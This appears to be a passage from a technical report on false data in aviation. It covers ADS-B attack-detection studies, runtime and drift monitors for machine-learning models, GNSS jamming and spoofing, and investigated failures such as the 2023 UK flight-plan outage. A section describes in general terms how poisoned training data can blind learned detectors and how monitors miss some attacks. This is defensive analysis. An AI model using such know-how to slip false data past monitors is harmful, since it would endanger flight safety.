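*Automatic dependent surveillance-broadcast (ADS-B) anomalous messages and attack type detection* (Ahmed et al., 2025) tested three models on nine kinds of attack. The best model, DeepGBM, was about 98 per cent accurate. It detected nearly every nonexistent aircraft but only 78 per cent of aircraft falsely shown as stationary. For delayed messages, the paper gives DeepGBM's detection rate as 34 per cent in one place and about 50 per cent in another.

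This experiment has a serious problem because all the genuine messages came from OpenSky and all the malicious ones came from OpenScope, an air traffic simulator. The models were given callsigns, latitudes and longitudes, so they may partly have learned to distinguish simulated from real traffic. Ahmed et al. could test this by running the detector on ordinary simulated flights with no attack. If it flagged many of them, the 98 per cent figure would be little evidence that it can detect attacks.

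| Study | Genuine data | False data | Detected | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habler and Shabtai | 417 recorded flights | Simulated changes to recorded flights | 97–99% of groups with noise or a substituted route, 37–65% with altitude drift | 4–6% of groups | 1 message for noise or a substituted route, 26–37 for altitude drift |
| *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (xLSTM) | Recorded flights | Simulated changes to recorded flights | 99.0%, or 91.2% for an unfamiliar attack | 1.2%, or 3.6% for an unfamiliar attack | 7.26 seconds of computing, time from start of attack not given |
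| Ahmed et al. (DeepGBM) | 180,716 recorded messages | 163,490 messages from a simulator | 34–100%, depending on the attack | About 1% of messages | Not given |

None of the three studies tested its detector on an attack known to have happened. Research that works directly with satellite-navigation signals has a similar limitation. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) acknowledges that its demonstration used simulated data and that real-world use needs further study. AlphaGalileo's *Teaching AI the laws of navigation* (2026), a press release for a new detector, says that conventional detectors collapse when an attack differs from those in their training data. Although the release is promotional, the xLSTM results also show accuracy falling on an unfamiliar attack, but by much less.

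### Monitors for camera models

A camera-based model needs a different kind of check, because there is no obvious predicted value to compare a single picture with. A runtime monitor can measure how much the picture differs from those used in training. The simplest monitor uses the model's confidence, but neural networks can assign very high confidence to pictures unlike any in their training data.

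A better monitor uses the model's representation of the picture, as the spectral-signature method does. The developer records the average representation of the training images and how much it varies. In service, the monitor calculates

$$d^2 = (r - \mu)^{\mathsf{T}} \Sigma^{-1} (r - \mu)$$

where *r* is the new picture's representation, *μ* is the training average and *Σ* is the covariance matrix. This is the innovation test with the training average in place of the predicted position.

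Suppose a landing model's representation had only two independent numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary picture with values of 1 and −1 would score 2. A picture of a snow-covered runway with values of 3 and 3 would score 18, above a threshold of 13.8. Real representations have hundreds of numbers that rarely follow a bell curve, so developers usually set the threshold from images held back from training.

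To estimate how often the monitor would raise a false alarm on landing images, a developer needs images from many approaches, at different airports and in different weather. A thousand frames from one approach show the same runway in the same light, so they are closer to one observation than to a thousand.

EASA's demonstration cases include the Daedalean landing system and an automatic taxiing system from a project with Boeing. It is unclear how well monitors of this kind would work on images from either system. Researchers often test these monitors on public collections in which the unfamiliar pictures show completely different things, such as house numbers for a model trained on animals and vehicles. Recognising an unfamiliar pattern of shadows on a runway is harder, so good results on those collections are weak evidence that the monitors would work in aviation.

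A monitor that detects unfamiliar pictures also does not detect every error or attack:

| Situation | Is the input unfamiliar? | Is the output wrong? | Is the input falsified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow covers the runway, but the model still finds its edges | Yes | No | No |
| At a familiar airport at dusk, the model mistakes a taxiway for the runway | No | Yes | No |
| An intruder replaces the live video with a recording of an earlier approach | No | Yes, for the aircraft's actual position | Yes |

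In the first case, the monitor may raise an alarm even though the model is right. In the second, nothing in the picture would trigger an alarm, but a comparison with the aircraft's navigation system could reveal the mistake. In the third, the model may interpret the recording correctly, so neither the picture nor the model's confidence would look unusual. A check against the aircraft's current altitude and motion would be more likely to expose the problem.

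### Drift tests

A drift test compares a batch of recent data with an older batch instead of judging one input. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x) \right|$$

If 60 per cent of old climb rates were below 2,000 ft/min and 55 per cent of new ones are, the gap at 2,000 ft/min is 5 percentage points. *D* is the largest such gap at any climb rate. For two batches of *n* independent samples each, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate raises an alarm when *D* exceeds about 1.36√(2/*n*).

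The threshold is about 1.9 percentage points with 10,000 samples in each batch, but less than 0.1 points with the five million position reports that EUROCONTROL receives in a day. Ordinary day-to-day changes in traffic could easily exceed the smaller threshold, so the test might raise an alarm almost every day.

The same test could miss an attack. If someone falsified 2,000 climb rates in an archive of 400 million, the distribution would move by at most 0.0005 percentage points. The threshold for comparing it with another archive of that size would be about 0.01 points, so the attack would have almost no effect on the result. As with spectral signatures, checking small groups helps. Among 40,000 samples for one aircraft type at one airport, 2,000 false values could move the distribution by as much as 5 points, compared with a threshold of about 1 point.

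An alarm from a drift test shows only that the two batches of data differ. Climb rates rise in winter because aircraft climb faster in cold air. Aircraft on a new route can be heavier because they carry more fuel, and a new fleet may climb differently from the old one. An attacker who changed the recorded climb rates by the same amount as any of these causes would produce the same test result.

Investigators have to find the cause from other information. If the change affects every aircraft and also occurred last winter, the season is a likely explanation. If it affects only aircraft with particular registration marks, they can check whether an airline has introduced new aircraft. A change that affects only the flights tracked by one ground station suggests a problem at that station, but investigators can't tell from this alone whether its equipment failed or someone tampered with it.

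### When the detector learns from suspect data

False data can compromise the learned detector that is meant to find it. An autoencoder trained on false tracks may learn to reconstruct them accurately, and they will then pass as normal.

False training data can also distort the threshold. Suppose 10 per cent of a detector's training groups contain false messages, and these groups have the largest rebuilding errors. If the developer sets the threshold so that 5 per cent of all groups exceed it, half of the false groups fall below it. In service, the detector would miss about half of similar attacks but appear to perform very well because it would raise few false alarms.

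The ADS-B experiments assume that their recorded flights are genuine. This is not entirely safe, because Park and colleagues found thousands of anomalous positions in OpenSky data, which two of the three detector studies used. These positions made up only about 0.001 per cent of the reports during the period of the GPS warning, so they would probably have little effect on a detector trained on worldwide traffic. They could matter more for a detector trained only on flights around Incheon.

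An attacker could also poison a detector. Ahmed et al. describe ADS-Bpois, a method published by Luo and colleagues in 2024 that creates inconspicuous false samples to disrupt detectors that learn from unlabelled ADS-B data. It is one of the few poisoning experiments on aviation data, but Ahmed et al. note that it offers no practical defence. *Authentic and Modified ADS-B Flight Data of Major Philippine Domestic Routes* (2026) provides recorded flights and versions of them with altered altitude, speed or position. It also includes what it calls poison data sets, although their stated purpose is to test detectors that are already trained.

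Checks based on physics are less exposed to this problem. Multilateration, for example, depends on the speed of light and the receivers' positions and clocks, none of which a model learns from old flights. But some of these checks use thresholds estimated from data. Park and colleagues judge each suspect position against neighbouring reports from the same aircraft, so a long, smooth false track could make its own positions look normal.

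### From simulated attacks to alarms in service

Researchers who simulate an attack know exactly when it began and can vary one thing at a time, for example by repeatedly halving the rate of an altitude drift until the detector stops finding it. Operators can learn the detector's limits from these tests, such as the slowest drift it finds within a minute.

False-alarm rates from these experiments are less reliable, even when they use recordings of genuine flights. The xLSTM researchers discarded flights with missing or incomplete data, and Ahmed et al. removed duplicate messages and those with missing values. A live system has to handle such data and may raise more false alarms as a result. A simulator might also easily leave out receiver clock errors, which produced most of Park and colleagues' suspect reports.

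Even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work. Suppose an operator applied the xLSTM detector to all 30,000 flights that EUROCONTROL handles in a day. If each flight lasted two hours and the detector tested it every eight minutes, there would be 450,000 tests a day. A false-alarm rate of 1.2 per cent would produce 5,400 false alarms.

An operator can get a better estimate of the false-alarm rate by running the detector on live traffic for a full year, to cover every season. Staff would investigate the alarms, but controllers would not see them. If the detector raised no false alarms in 3,000 independent tests, the operator could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 0.1 per cent. At 450,000 tests a day, that could still mean up to 450 false alarms daily, so the operator would need many more tests without a false alarm before showing the alarms to controllers.

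## Satellite-navigation interference observed in service

Interference with satellite navigation is the best-documented case of false operational data in aviation. It affects hundreds of flights a day, and pilots, airlines and volunteers with radio receivers record it. Jamming blocks the satellites' signals with radio noise. Spoofing imitates the signals, so a receiver calculates a false position or time. Airliners mostly use the American GPS, one of several global navigation satellite systems (GNSS).

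Satellite-navigation signals are easy to overpower because they travel more than 20,000 km and arrive very weak. Armed forces cause most of the serious deliberate interference, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association. They usually target drones and missiles, but passing airliners use the same signals.

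### How a false position spreads

Pilots usually notice jamming quickly, because systems that need GPS stop working. Spoofing is harder to notice because the receiver still produces a position, sometimes without any warning in the cockpit. Several other systems then use that position or the time that comes with it.

The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a stored map of the ground. If an aircraft at 8,000 ft over the sea receives a false position among 9,000 ft mountains, the system can issue a "pull up" warning. The opposite error is more dangerous, because an aircraft approaching real mountains may get no warning if its false position is over the sea. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) quotes the president of the international pilots' federation, who fears that crews will stop trusting these warnings after hearing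 so many false ones.

Aircraft clocks also take their time from GPS. Controllers and pilots exchange text messages over a data link that depends on this time, so interference can cut the link.

Inertial sensors need no outside signal, but their small errors build up over hours, so on many aircraft a computer uses GPS to correct the inertial position. A false GPS position can then shift an accurate inertial position towards it, and the two will agree when the crew compare them. The inertial check on ADS-B tracks described earlier is therefore independent of GPS only if it uses uncorrected inertial data.

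The aircraft broadcasts the false position over ADS-B to controllers, other aircraft and anyone recording the signal. The fault can also outlast the interference. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner at 450 knots covers about 420 km in 30 minutes, so its data may still be unreliable far from the transmitter.

### How organisations count interference

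IATA counts how often aircraft lose GPS. More than 300 operators contribute recorded flight data, so the count does not depend on pilots filing reports. The rate doubled from 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, then barely moved, to a provisional 57.1 in 2025. (The Indian newspaper Telangana Today gives an earlier IATA estimate of 59.)

This levelling-off is poor evidence that spoofing has levelled off. A receiver that accepts a fake signal has not lost GPS, so the loss rate can miss spoofing, and in February 2026 IATA was still developing a separate measure for it. Between 2023 and 2025 the loss rate rose by 43 per cent. Reported jamming rose by 67 per cent and reported spoofing by 193 per cent over the same period, according to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026). The spoofing figure should be treated with some caution, because the Irish broadcaster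 RTÉ gives 193 per cent as the increase in all interference.

Public trackers such as GPSJAM infer interference from the quality codes in ADS-B messages. One code gives the estimated accuracy of the position, and another gives a radius that should contain the true position. US rules require most ADS-B positions to be accurate to within 0.05 nautical miles, or about 93 m. When a jammer overpowers some of the satellite signals, the receiver's estimate becomes less certain and the codes fall. If many aircraft in one area broadcast low codes at the same time, jamming is more likely than a fault in each receiver.

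The codes are much less useful for detecting spoofing, since Park and colleagues found acceptable codes on nearly all the anomalous positions in their Korean data. IATA recommends that air traffic systems alert controllers when the codes fall. Such alerts should catch jamming but, judging by the Korean data, would miss most spoofing.

| Event | Count of GPS losses | Quality codes | Pilot reports |
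|---|---|---|---|
| A jammer blocks GPS for ten minutes | Includes it | Fall | Include it if the crew file one |
| A receiver accepts a fake signal | May miss it | May stay normal | Include it only if the crew notice |
| A receiver breaks down | May include it | Fall | May wrongly call it interference |

EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which quotes Aviation Week. According to the article, actual events are believed to be 50 times as frequent as reported ones. If the 6,000 are reports, there would be 300,000 events a year, or about 820 a day. SkAI, a Swiss company that runs the tracker GPSWise, estimates that interference of all kinds affects about 900 flights a day, as Hunt reports. The two daily figures are close, but the first covers only spoofing and depends on the factor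 of 50, which is a rough guess.

IATA's figures imply about 2.1 million GPS losses in 2024, roughly five times the 430,000 jamming and spoofing incidents that RTÉ gives for that year. IATA's 54 accidents in 2024, at 1.42 per million flights, correspond to about 38 million flights, and its rate of GPS loss was 56.1 per 1,000 flights. A single flight can lose GPS several times, and solar storms and equipment faults also cause losses. The airlines that share data with IATA may also fly through affected regions more than average.

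An event over the North Sea coast on 9 November 2026 shows how much counts of affected aircraft depend on the method used. The crews of seven aircraft approaching Amsterdam reported trouble with satellite navigation. GPSWise counted around fifty affected aircraft, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). The creator of GPSJAM counted about 80 over a wider area that included Belgium, eastern England and north-western Germany, according to UA.News' *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026). Belgium's air traffic provider said it had received no reports that day. The Dutch provider considers jamming the likely cause, but nobody has established who was responsible.

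### Where it happens

According to IATA's summary, EASA's safety bulletin lists interference around the Black Sea, the eastern Mediterranean, the Middle East, the Baltic and the Arctic, and in parts of eastern Europe. IATA's own data also show interference in places including Iceland, Brazil, Delhi, Yangon and Cape Town. IATA-ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) reports that signal losses have also risen sharply since September 2025 in Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean.

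Finland had 1,704 reported cases of interference in 2025, or 4.7 a day, and 421 in the first two months of 2026, or 7.1 a day, according to Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026). AVweb's *Military GPS Jamming Under Scrutiny In Fatal New Mexico Medevac Crash* cites only 40 reported disruptions in the continental United States in 2025, down from 50 in 2024 but up from four in 2020. The American total is low partly because it depends on reports, and a 2026 audit found that the FAA had few other ways to learn of interference.

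### The audit of the FAA

In *Aviation Cybersecurity* (21 September 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the security of eight selected FAA systems that depend on radio signals with guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. GAO found that the FAA had identified jamming and spoofing as threats but had not completed the assessments needed to address them. The FAA also had no defined way to detect all threats to its radio signals in real time.

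*GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026) reports that seven of the eight systems lacked a formal risk assessment. The FAA relied instead on one general assessment for all of them, according to *The FAA Knows Someone Could Fake Its Air Traffic Instructions* (2026) on the commentary site Bureaucracy Times. GAO objected that this treated every system as about equally exposed, whatever its design and existing protections. A security standard that NIST had replaced in 2021 was still cited for four systems, and five systems lacked required controls, such as contingency plans.

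The FAA has a network that corrects GPS signals and can flag poor performance. It cannot detect spoofing, perhaps because a fake signal aimed at aircraft elsewhere may never reach the network's fixed ground stations.

FAA officials told GAO auditors that tight budgets were a main reason the agency lacks round-the-clock monitoring, according to *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026). The FAA therefore investigates after someone reports a problem. In 2022, interference near Dallas that GAO attributes to spoofing confused controllers and delayed more than 230 departures. Unless it has its own checks, a tool such as SMART, which uses flight paths, could take in false positions before FAA staff knew about them.

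GAO made nine recommendations, and the Department of Transportation agreed with all of them on the FAA's behalf. The recommendations include continuous monitoring for interference, jamming and spoofing, and stronger authentication for the text messages that aircraft exchange with controllers and airlines. Senator Ron Wyden, quoted in the Arizona Daily Star's *Senator warns FAA over insecure air traffic control links*, blamed the FAA for not already requiring secure communications.

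### The New Mexico air ambulance crash

On 14 May 2026, a Beech King Air air ambulance crashed in New Mexico during a military jamming exercise, killing both pilots and two flight nurses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, set out the sequence in NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026):

| Local time | Event | Interval between recorded ADS-B reports |
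|---|---|---|
| 23:58:39 | The aircraft has left Roswell for Ruidoso | Grows from 2–3 seconds to about a minute |
| 00:00:26 | A controller tells the crew they are 1,000 ft too high, and the pilot reports losing GPS and asks for a heading | About a minute |
| 00:01:17 | The controller phones a supervisor to have the jamming stopped | About a minute |
| About 00:05 | The supervisor contacts the military | About a minute |
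| 00:07:34 | The aircraft continues north under the controller's guidance | Returns to 2–3 seconds |
| After 00:08 | The crew report seeing Ruidoso, and the controller clears them for a visual approach | 2–3 seconds |
| About 00:10 | The supervisor tells the military it can resume jamming | Grows to about a minute at 00:10:27 |
| About 00:15 | The aircraft hits the Capitan Mountains | No further reports |

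The sky was clear but moonless, and the mountains lay between the aircraft and the airport. The crew's briefing had included an official notice of the jamming. Three other aircraft reported losing GPS, and the crew of one had trouble identifying a ground-based navigation aid.

The NTSB has not determined what caused the crash or said what part, if any, the jamming played. Its final report is expected in 2027, according to Funk (2026) in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*. Experts told Funk that the pilots should have been able to land safely using ground-based aids or by flying visually.

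The NTSB's preliminary report names no factors in the crash, although UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) describes it as the first in which the NTSB has held jamming to be a factor. The laboratory's Todd Humphreys has taken part in tests at the nearby missile range, some of which use spoofing. He says the Army placed jammers around the range so that the fake signals would not mislead civilian aircraft. The Army apparently considered it safer for those aircraft to have no GPS position than a false one.

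### What people do when they distrust the signal

Before departure, crews can check official notices and confirm that the route and destination have procedures that do not need satellites. IATA advises them to compare their position in flight with ground-based radio aids, inertial data and landmarks, and to check it with the controller before they try to fix anything. They can then deselect GPS, navigate by the radio aids or ask the controller for headings. Some crews also manually disconnect the clock from GPS or silence the terrain warnings, but silencing the warnings removes any real alarms as well as the false ones.

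Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, an article for EASA's air operations community, notes that crews may not know at first whether the fault is in their own aircraft or affects everyone nearby. A controller who hears the same complaint from several aircraft can often tell which it is.

Controllers can guide aircraft by radar and offer a conventional landing procedure, such as the Instrument Landing System (ILS), which uses ground transmitters. IATA also wants air traffic providers to run a warning system that compares each aircraft's altitude with the minimum safe altitude for the area. Aircraft measure their altitude from air pressure, so GPS interference does not affect the measurement. These measures all require working ground equipment, and IATA urges governments to keep enough of it when they retire older navigation aids.

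After landing, the crew record the problem in the maintenance log and file a report. Mechanics then check whether the receiver was faulty, because an interference report is useful to the authorities only if equipment failure has been ruled out. Mondo reports a recommendation to reset all systems after an affected flight to clear corrupted data from the aircraft's memory.

### Affected flights in training archives

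Resetting the aircraft does not correct its recorded track. A crew may stop using GPS within a minute, but the aircraft can keep broadcasting the false position, and ground receivers will store it. The pilots' report usually goes to a separate safety database, so a developer who downloads the tracks years later may see no sign that anyone distrusted them.

The harm depends on what the model predicts. Spoofing can directly corrupt the examples for a model that predicts horizontal flight paths. It should do less damage to the examples for a model that predicts climb rates, because the altitude in these reports normally comes from air pressure.

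Jamming can distort climb rates without adding false values to the data. In the first nine minutes of jamming in New Mexico, the ADS-B record gained about nine reports, one a minute, instead of the more than 200 expected at the normal interval. If an aircraft climbs at 2,000 ft/min for 30 seconds and then flies level for 30 seconds, frequent reports show both phases, but two reports a minute apart falsely show a steady climb at 1,000 ft/min. Radar can fill such gaps in a combined archive like EUROCONTROL's, but a model trained on ADS-B alone would learn from the wrong rate.

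Developers can remove records whose quality codes are poor, which eliminates much of the data affected by jamming but leaves most of the spoofed data. Filters for impossible jumps, like the one Park and colleagues used, catch some of the rest. A developer could also use pilot reports to mark suspect tracks, but over the Netherlands that would have marked seven aircraft out of 50 or more.

Official notices, by contrast, may lead developers to discard too much data. The New Mexico notice warned that GPS might be unavailable within 326 nautical miles at 25,000 ft, an area about twice the size of France. Deleting every track inside it would probably remove a lot of sound data. Doing the same around the Baltic or the Black Sea, where interference is frequent, could leave a model with few examples from the places where its live data are most likely to be false. It seems better to keep these flights,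 mark them as suspect and replace their positions with radar or multilateration data where possible.

Interference counts do not measure how much these tracks change a model's predictions. A developer could measure this by training one model on the full archive and another on a version with the suspect tracks removed or corrected, then testing both on flights whose positions radar has confirmed. The developer should compare the models separately in affected and unaffected regions, because a small average difference could hide a large one around the Baltic.

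The published accounts also do not show how an AI system would respond to interference in service, because they describe the decisions of pilots and controllers. In New Mexico, ADS-B reports became sparser 1 minute and 47 seconds before the pilot told the controller about the loss of GPS, so a model receiving that feed would have had evidence of a problem before the pilot's report. Researchers could replay the recording to test whether a given model would raise an alarm or keep predicting from the last position it had.

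## Investigated failures caused by bad data

The four failures in this section involved conventional software, whose rules engineers wrote by hand, rather than machine learning. They are still relevant to AI because investigators and officials recorded how people found the fault, who decided to stop relying on the system, what evidence they had and what the consequences were. Two were in ground systems that handle flight information, and two were in aircraft flight controls.

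### The UK flight-plan failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans for UK airspace. The plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, complied fully with international rules, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

A flight plan describes a route partly as a list of waypoints, which are named positions. EUROCONTROL converts each plan into a European format, adds more waypoints along the route and sends the result to NATS, the UK's main air traffic provider. A NATS program called FPRSA-R then extracts the part of the route inside UK airspace, which is all that UK controllers need.

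The program found where the flight would enter UK airspace and then looked for the exit. It accepted a waypoint as the exit only if the airline's original plan also contained it. EUROCONTROL had added the first two candidates, so the program rejected them. EUROCONTROL had also added the third, Deauville in northern France (DVL), but the original plan contained a different DVL, Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program compared only the codes, so it accepted Deauville and produced a route that left UK airspace before entering it.

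A check in the software detected the impossible route, and the program disconnected itself so that no false data would reach controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan with the same software and disconnected itself too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

The airline had stated its route correctly in the flight plan, and nobody had corrupted the plan, so it had integrity in both senses. It would have passed a signature check or a cyclic redundancy check. The program introduced the false information when it treated two places more than 6,000 km apart as one. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another waypoint, so comparing positions would have been a sensible precaution.

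Engineers needed almost four and a half hours to isolate the flight plan. The error log recorded an error and its time, but not which flight was involved. Restarting the program did not help, because the messaging system still had the plan at the front of a queue and resent it whenever the program reconnected. The engineers had paused the flow of new messages, but did not know that this one was waiting in a separate queue.

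| Local time | Diagnosis and repair | Limit on flights |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both processors disconnect themselves | None |
| 08:59 | On-site engineers restart the software | None |
| 09:06 | They phone a specialist, who is on call at home | None |
| 10:12 | The specialist agrees to come in for a full restart | None |
| 11:00 | The specialist is still on the way | 360 an hour |
| 11:53 | The specialist has arrived, and the team contacts a design expert | 360 an hour |
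| 12:39 | The design expert calls the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft | 60 an hour |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer has staff move the waiting messages to another queue, which isolates the plan | 60 an hour, then 30 from 13:00 |
| 13:26 | The program processes a batch of test plans | 30 an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 an hour |
| 15:24 | | NATS begins to ease the limits |
| 18:03 | | None |

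The manufacturer found a way to isolate the plan within 19 minutes of joining the first call, before anyone understood why the plan had stopped the program. NATS acknowledges in its investigation that contacting the manufacturer earlier would most likely have shortened the failure. Its staff had followed the escalation procedure, which required them to try each level of support in turn. The independent Civil Aviation Authority review also found that no one person was in charge of the whole incident and that NATS lacked clear documents on how its systems were connected.

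The operations supervisors decided to restrict traffic before anyone had diagnosed the fault. At 10:00 they met with the airspace capacity manager and the senior engineer on duty to decide what limits they would need if the repair failed. The controllers' system had held four hours of flight data when automatic processing stopped at 08:32. About two and a half hours' worth was left by the meeting, and it was becoming less accurate as aircraft changed their routes, speeds and departure times. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the program handled 700 to 800 at busy times. The supervisors therefore set the limits according to how much data staff could keep up to date, and tightened them as the stored data ran out.

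NATS found no safety incidents caused by the failure, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 people and cost airlines about £65 million. The panel estimated that the total cost was likely £75 million to £100 million.

NATS estimated that a larger manual backup, with about 200 extra staff, could provide 80 per cent of the program's capacity during the seven busiest months and would cost £10.75 million a year. Even if it had prevented the entire cost of this failure, a similar one would have to occur every seven to nine years to justify the expense. NATS also expected so much manual typing to introduce dangerous errors. The panel agreed that a backup on that scale was not justified.

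### Should the program have continued without the plan?

The panel thought the program should have set the plan aside and carried on with the others. NATS replied that the software could not tell whether one plan was faulty or many, and that an unfinished plan could not simply go to staff for manual entry. The manufacturer was also concerned about losing messages, because a later update to a flight makes no sense if the original plan is missing. The controller could then have no data on an aircraft arriving in UK airspace.

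These objections are reasonable against deleting a plan silently, but weaker against setting it aside with an alarm. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the system should not have given the backup the same data that had just stopped the main processor.

New evidence in July 2024 strengthened the panel's argument. NATS had tested the original 2018 version of the program with the same flight plan and found that it would have sent the plan to staff and kept processing the other plans. That version had a separate check for nonsensical routes. The manufacturer largely rewrote the software in 2021 to accommodate a change to Scottish airspace, and the new version lacked the check. NATS had not known that the check existed.

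Both versions also lacked a rule for handling duplicate waypoints that would have prevented the mistake. NATS had described the rule in its design document, but the manufacturer's programmers left it out of the code, and the acceptance tests did not reveal this. The aviation authority audited neither the 2018 program nor the 2021 change because it considered a serious effect on safety unlikely. It was right about safety, but lost airspace capacity counted for little under its criteria.

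NATS and the manufacturer said that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the failure, and noted that the program had successfully processed 15 million plans. That record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If each plan were an independent test, 15 million successes would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of about one in five million. At the program's average of about 8,300 plans a day, that rate would mean a failure about every 20 months. Many of the 15 million plans were also processed before the software was rewritten in 2021, so they did not test the version that failed.

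A developer who retrains a model faces the same problem. The old model's service record does not apply to the new one, even if the new one scores better on the usual tests.

Before restarting the UK system, engineers ran test plans and checked that the output was accurate. They then added a filter to block the combination of waypoints that had caused the failure, and installed a permanent correction on the night of 18 September. Running the program with a known fault for three weeks was defensible because the engineers could describe exactly which flight plans would trigger it. A developer who suspects that a model has learned from poisoned data often cannot describe the trigger, so cannot write such a filter.

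### The US NOTAM outage of January 2023

Pilots in the United States check notices called NOTAMs before they take off, which warn of closed runways, broken navigation aids and restricted airspace. The system that distributes them became unreliable late on 10 January 2023, and the next morning the FAA stopped departures across the country.

In *Written Statement Of Billy Nolen, Acting Administrator Federal Aviation Administration*, Nolen (2023) told a Senate committee how the FAA responded. The FAA had three backup databases, one in Oklahoma City and two in Atlantic City. Technicians switched to a backup during the night, and by early morning the system appeared to be working again. But the notices still had formatting problems, so air traffic managers ordered the technicians to rebuild the databases.

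Nolen ordered the ground stop at about 7:15 a.m., after consulting airlines and safety experts. Nobody had reported any effect on flights overnight, but the morning rush was about to begin. The FAA (2023) said at the time that the pause would allow it to "validate the integrity of flight and safety information". The FAA was therefore willing to stop departures without proof that a particular notice was wrong, because it could not yet show that the notices were right.

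The FAA tested the rebuilt system before lifting the ground stop. Nolen says the stop ended at 9:07 a.m., but the FAA said in a statement marked 8:50 that it was already over. Departures had resumed even earlier at Newark and Atlanta, where traffic was congested.

That evening, the FAA traced the outage to a damaged database file. Eight days later, it announced that contractors had accidentally deleted files while trying to correct the synchronisation between the live database and a backup. Fox Business' *FAA tells lawmakers it made several changes* reports that attempts to restore the files also contributed to the outage. The FAA found no evidence of an attack.

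The FAA restored the deleted files from backup tapes. Brewer (2023), the chief records officer of the US National Archives, had asked whether the FAA had destroyed government records, and closed the matter after learning of the restoration. About 1,300 flights were cancelled and nearly 10,000 delayed, according to Government Accountability Office figures reported by FedScoop.

A backup that copies every change immediately also copies every mistake. This may be why a database backup could not be relied on, since the FAA later added a one-hour delay before changes reach one of the backups. If a technician deletes a file at 8 p.m., that backup keeps the file until 9 p.m., which gives staff an hour to notice the mistake.

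The delay also makes the backup less current. A controller who switched to it at 8:40 might not see a runway closure notice issued at 8:10. Staff would have to find and re-enter the missing notices before relying on it. The same trade-off applies to copies of AI training data, but a one-hour delay would be far too short, because poisoned records can go unnoticed for months. A developer also needs older copies, stored where routine synchronisation cannot change them.

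The FAA now also requires at least two people to be present when anyone works on the database, with a federal employee supervising. According to the GAO, the outage led the agency to assess the risks of its other air traffic systems. The FAA shut down the older part of the NOTAM system in April 2026, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Claims Victory in First Phase of NOTAM Overhaul* (2026).

### The Airbus A320 action of November 2025

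On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down without a command from the crew. It lost some altitude, recovered, and diverted to Tampa, where several passengers went to hospital.

Airbus's preliminary analysis pointed to one of the elevator and aileron computers, which convert commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the computer when it ran a recent software version. A charged particle can change a value in a computer's memory, so a correctly received command can later become wrong.

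On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to act, and EASA issued an emergency airworthiness directive the same day. It required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the aircraft flew again with passengers, with a limited allowance for flights to a maintenance base. EASA was concerned that, in the worst case, an unintended elevator movement could put more load on the aircraft than its structure could bear.

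EASA acted on one incident and a plausible explanation for it. It described the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor. The agency had good reason not to wait for a second incident or a final report, because an aircraft could be lost and the repair usually took a few hours.

The action covered about 6,000 aircraft. Mechanics reinstalled the previous software version on most of them, but some older aircraft needed different hardware. Airlines cancelled and delayed flights over the weekend, but by 1 December Airbus said fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the change.

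The rollback could be quick because the previous version was already approved, had a record in service and was still compatible with the aircraft. NATS would probably have found a rollback much harder in 2023. Its 2018 software could have handled the flight plan from Los Angeles, but the manufacturer had written the 2021 version for a different arrangement of airspace. An operator that keeps an old AI model as a fallback may likewise find the rollback easy or difficult. The old weights may be sound, but the model may no longer accept current inputs or may not have been trained on current routes.

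### The Boeing 737 MAX groundings

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the angle of attack was too high. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and an aircraft can stall if the angle is too large. The plane had two sensors for measuring this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

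On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS acted on the false reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated the sensor, and they could not establish that mechanics had tested it properly after installing it.

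The aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight. That crew had stopped the nose-down movements by switching off the electric trim, which MCAS used, and continued to Jakarta, but they did not record in the maintenance log that they had switched off the trim or that a stall warning had continued throughout the flight. Mechanics therefore worked from an incomplete account, and the airline put the aircraft back into service the next morning.

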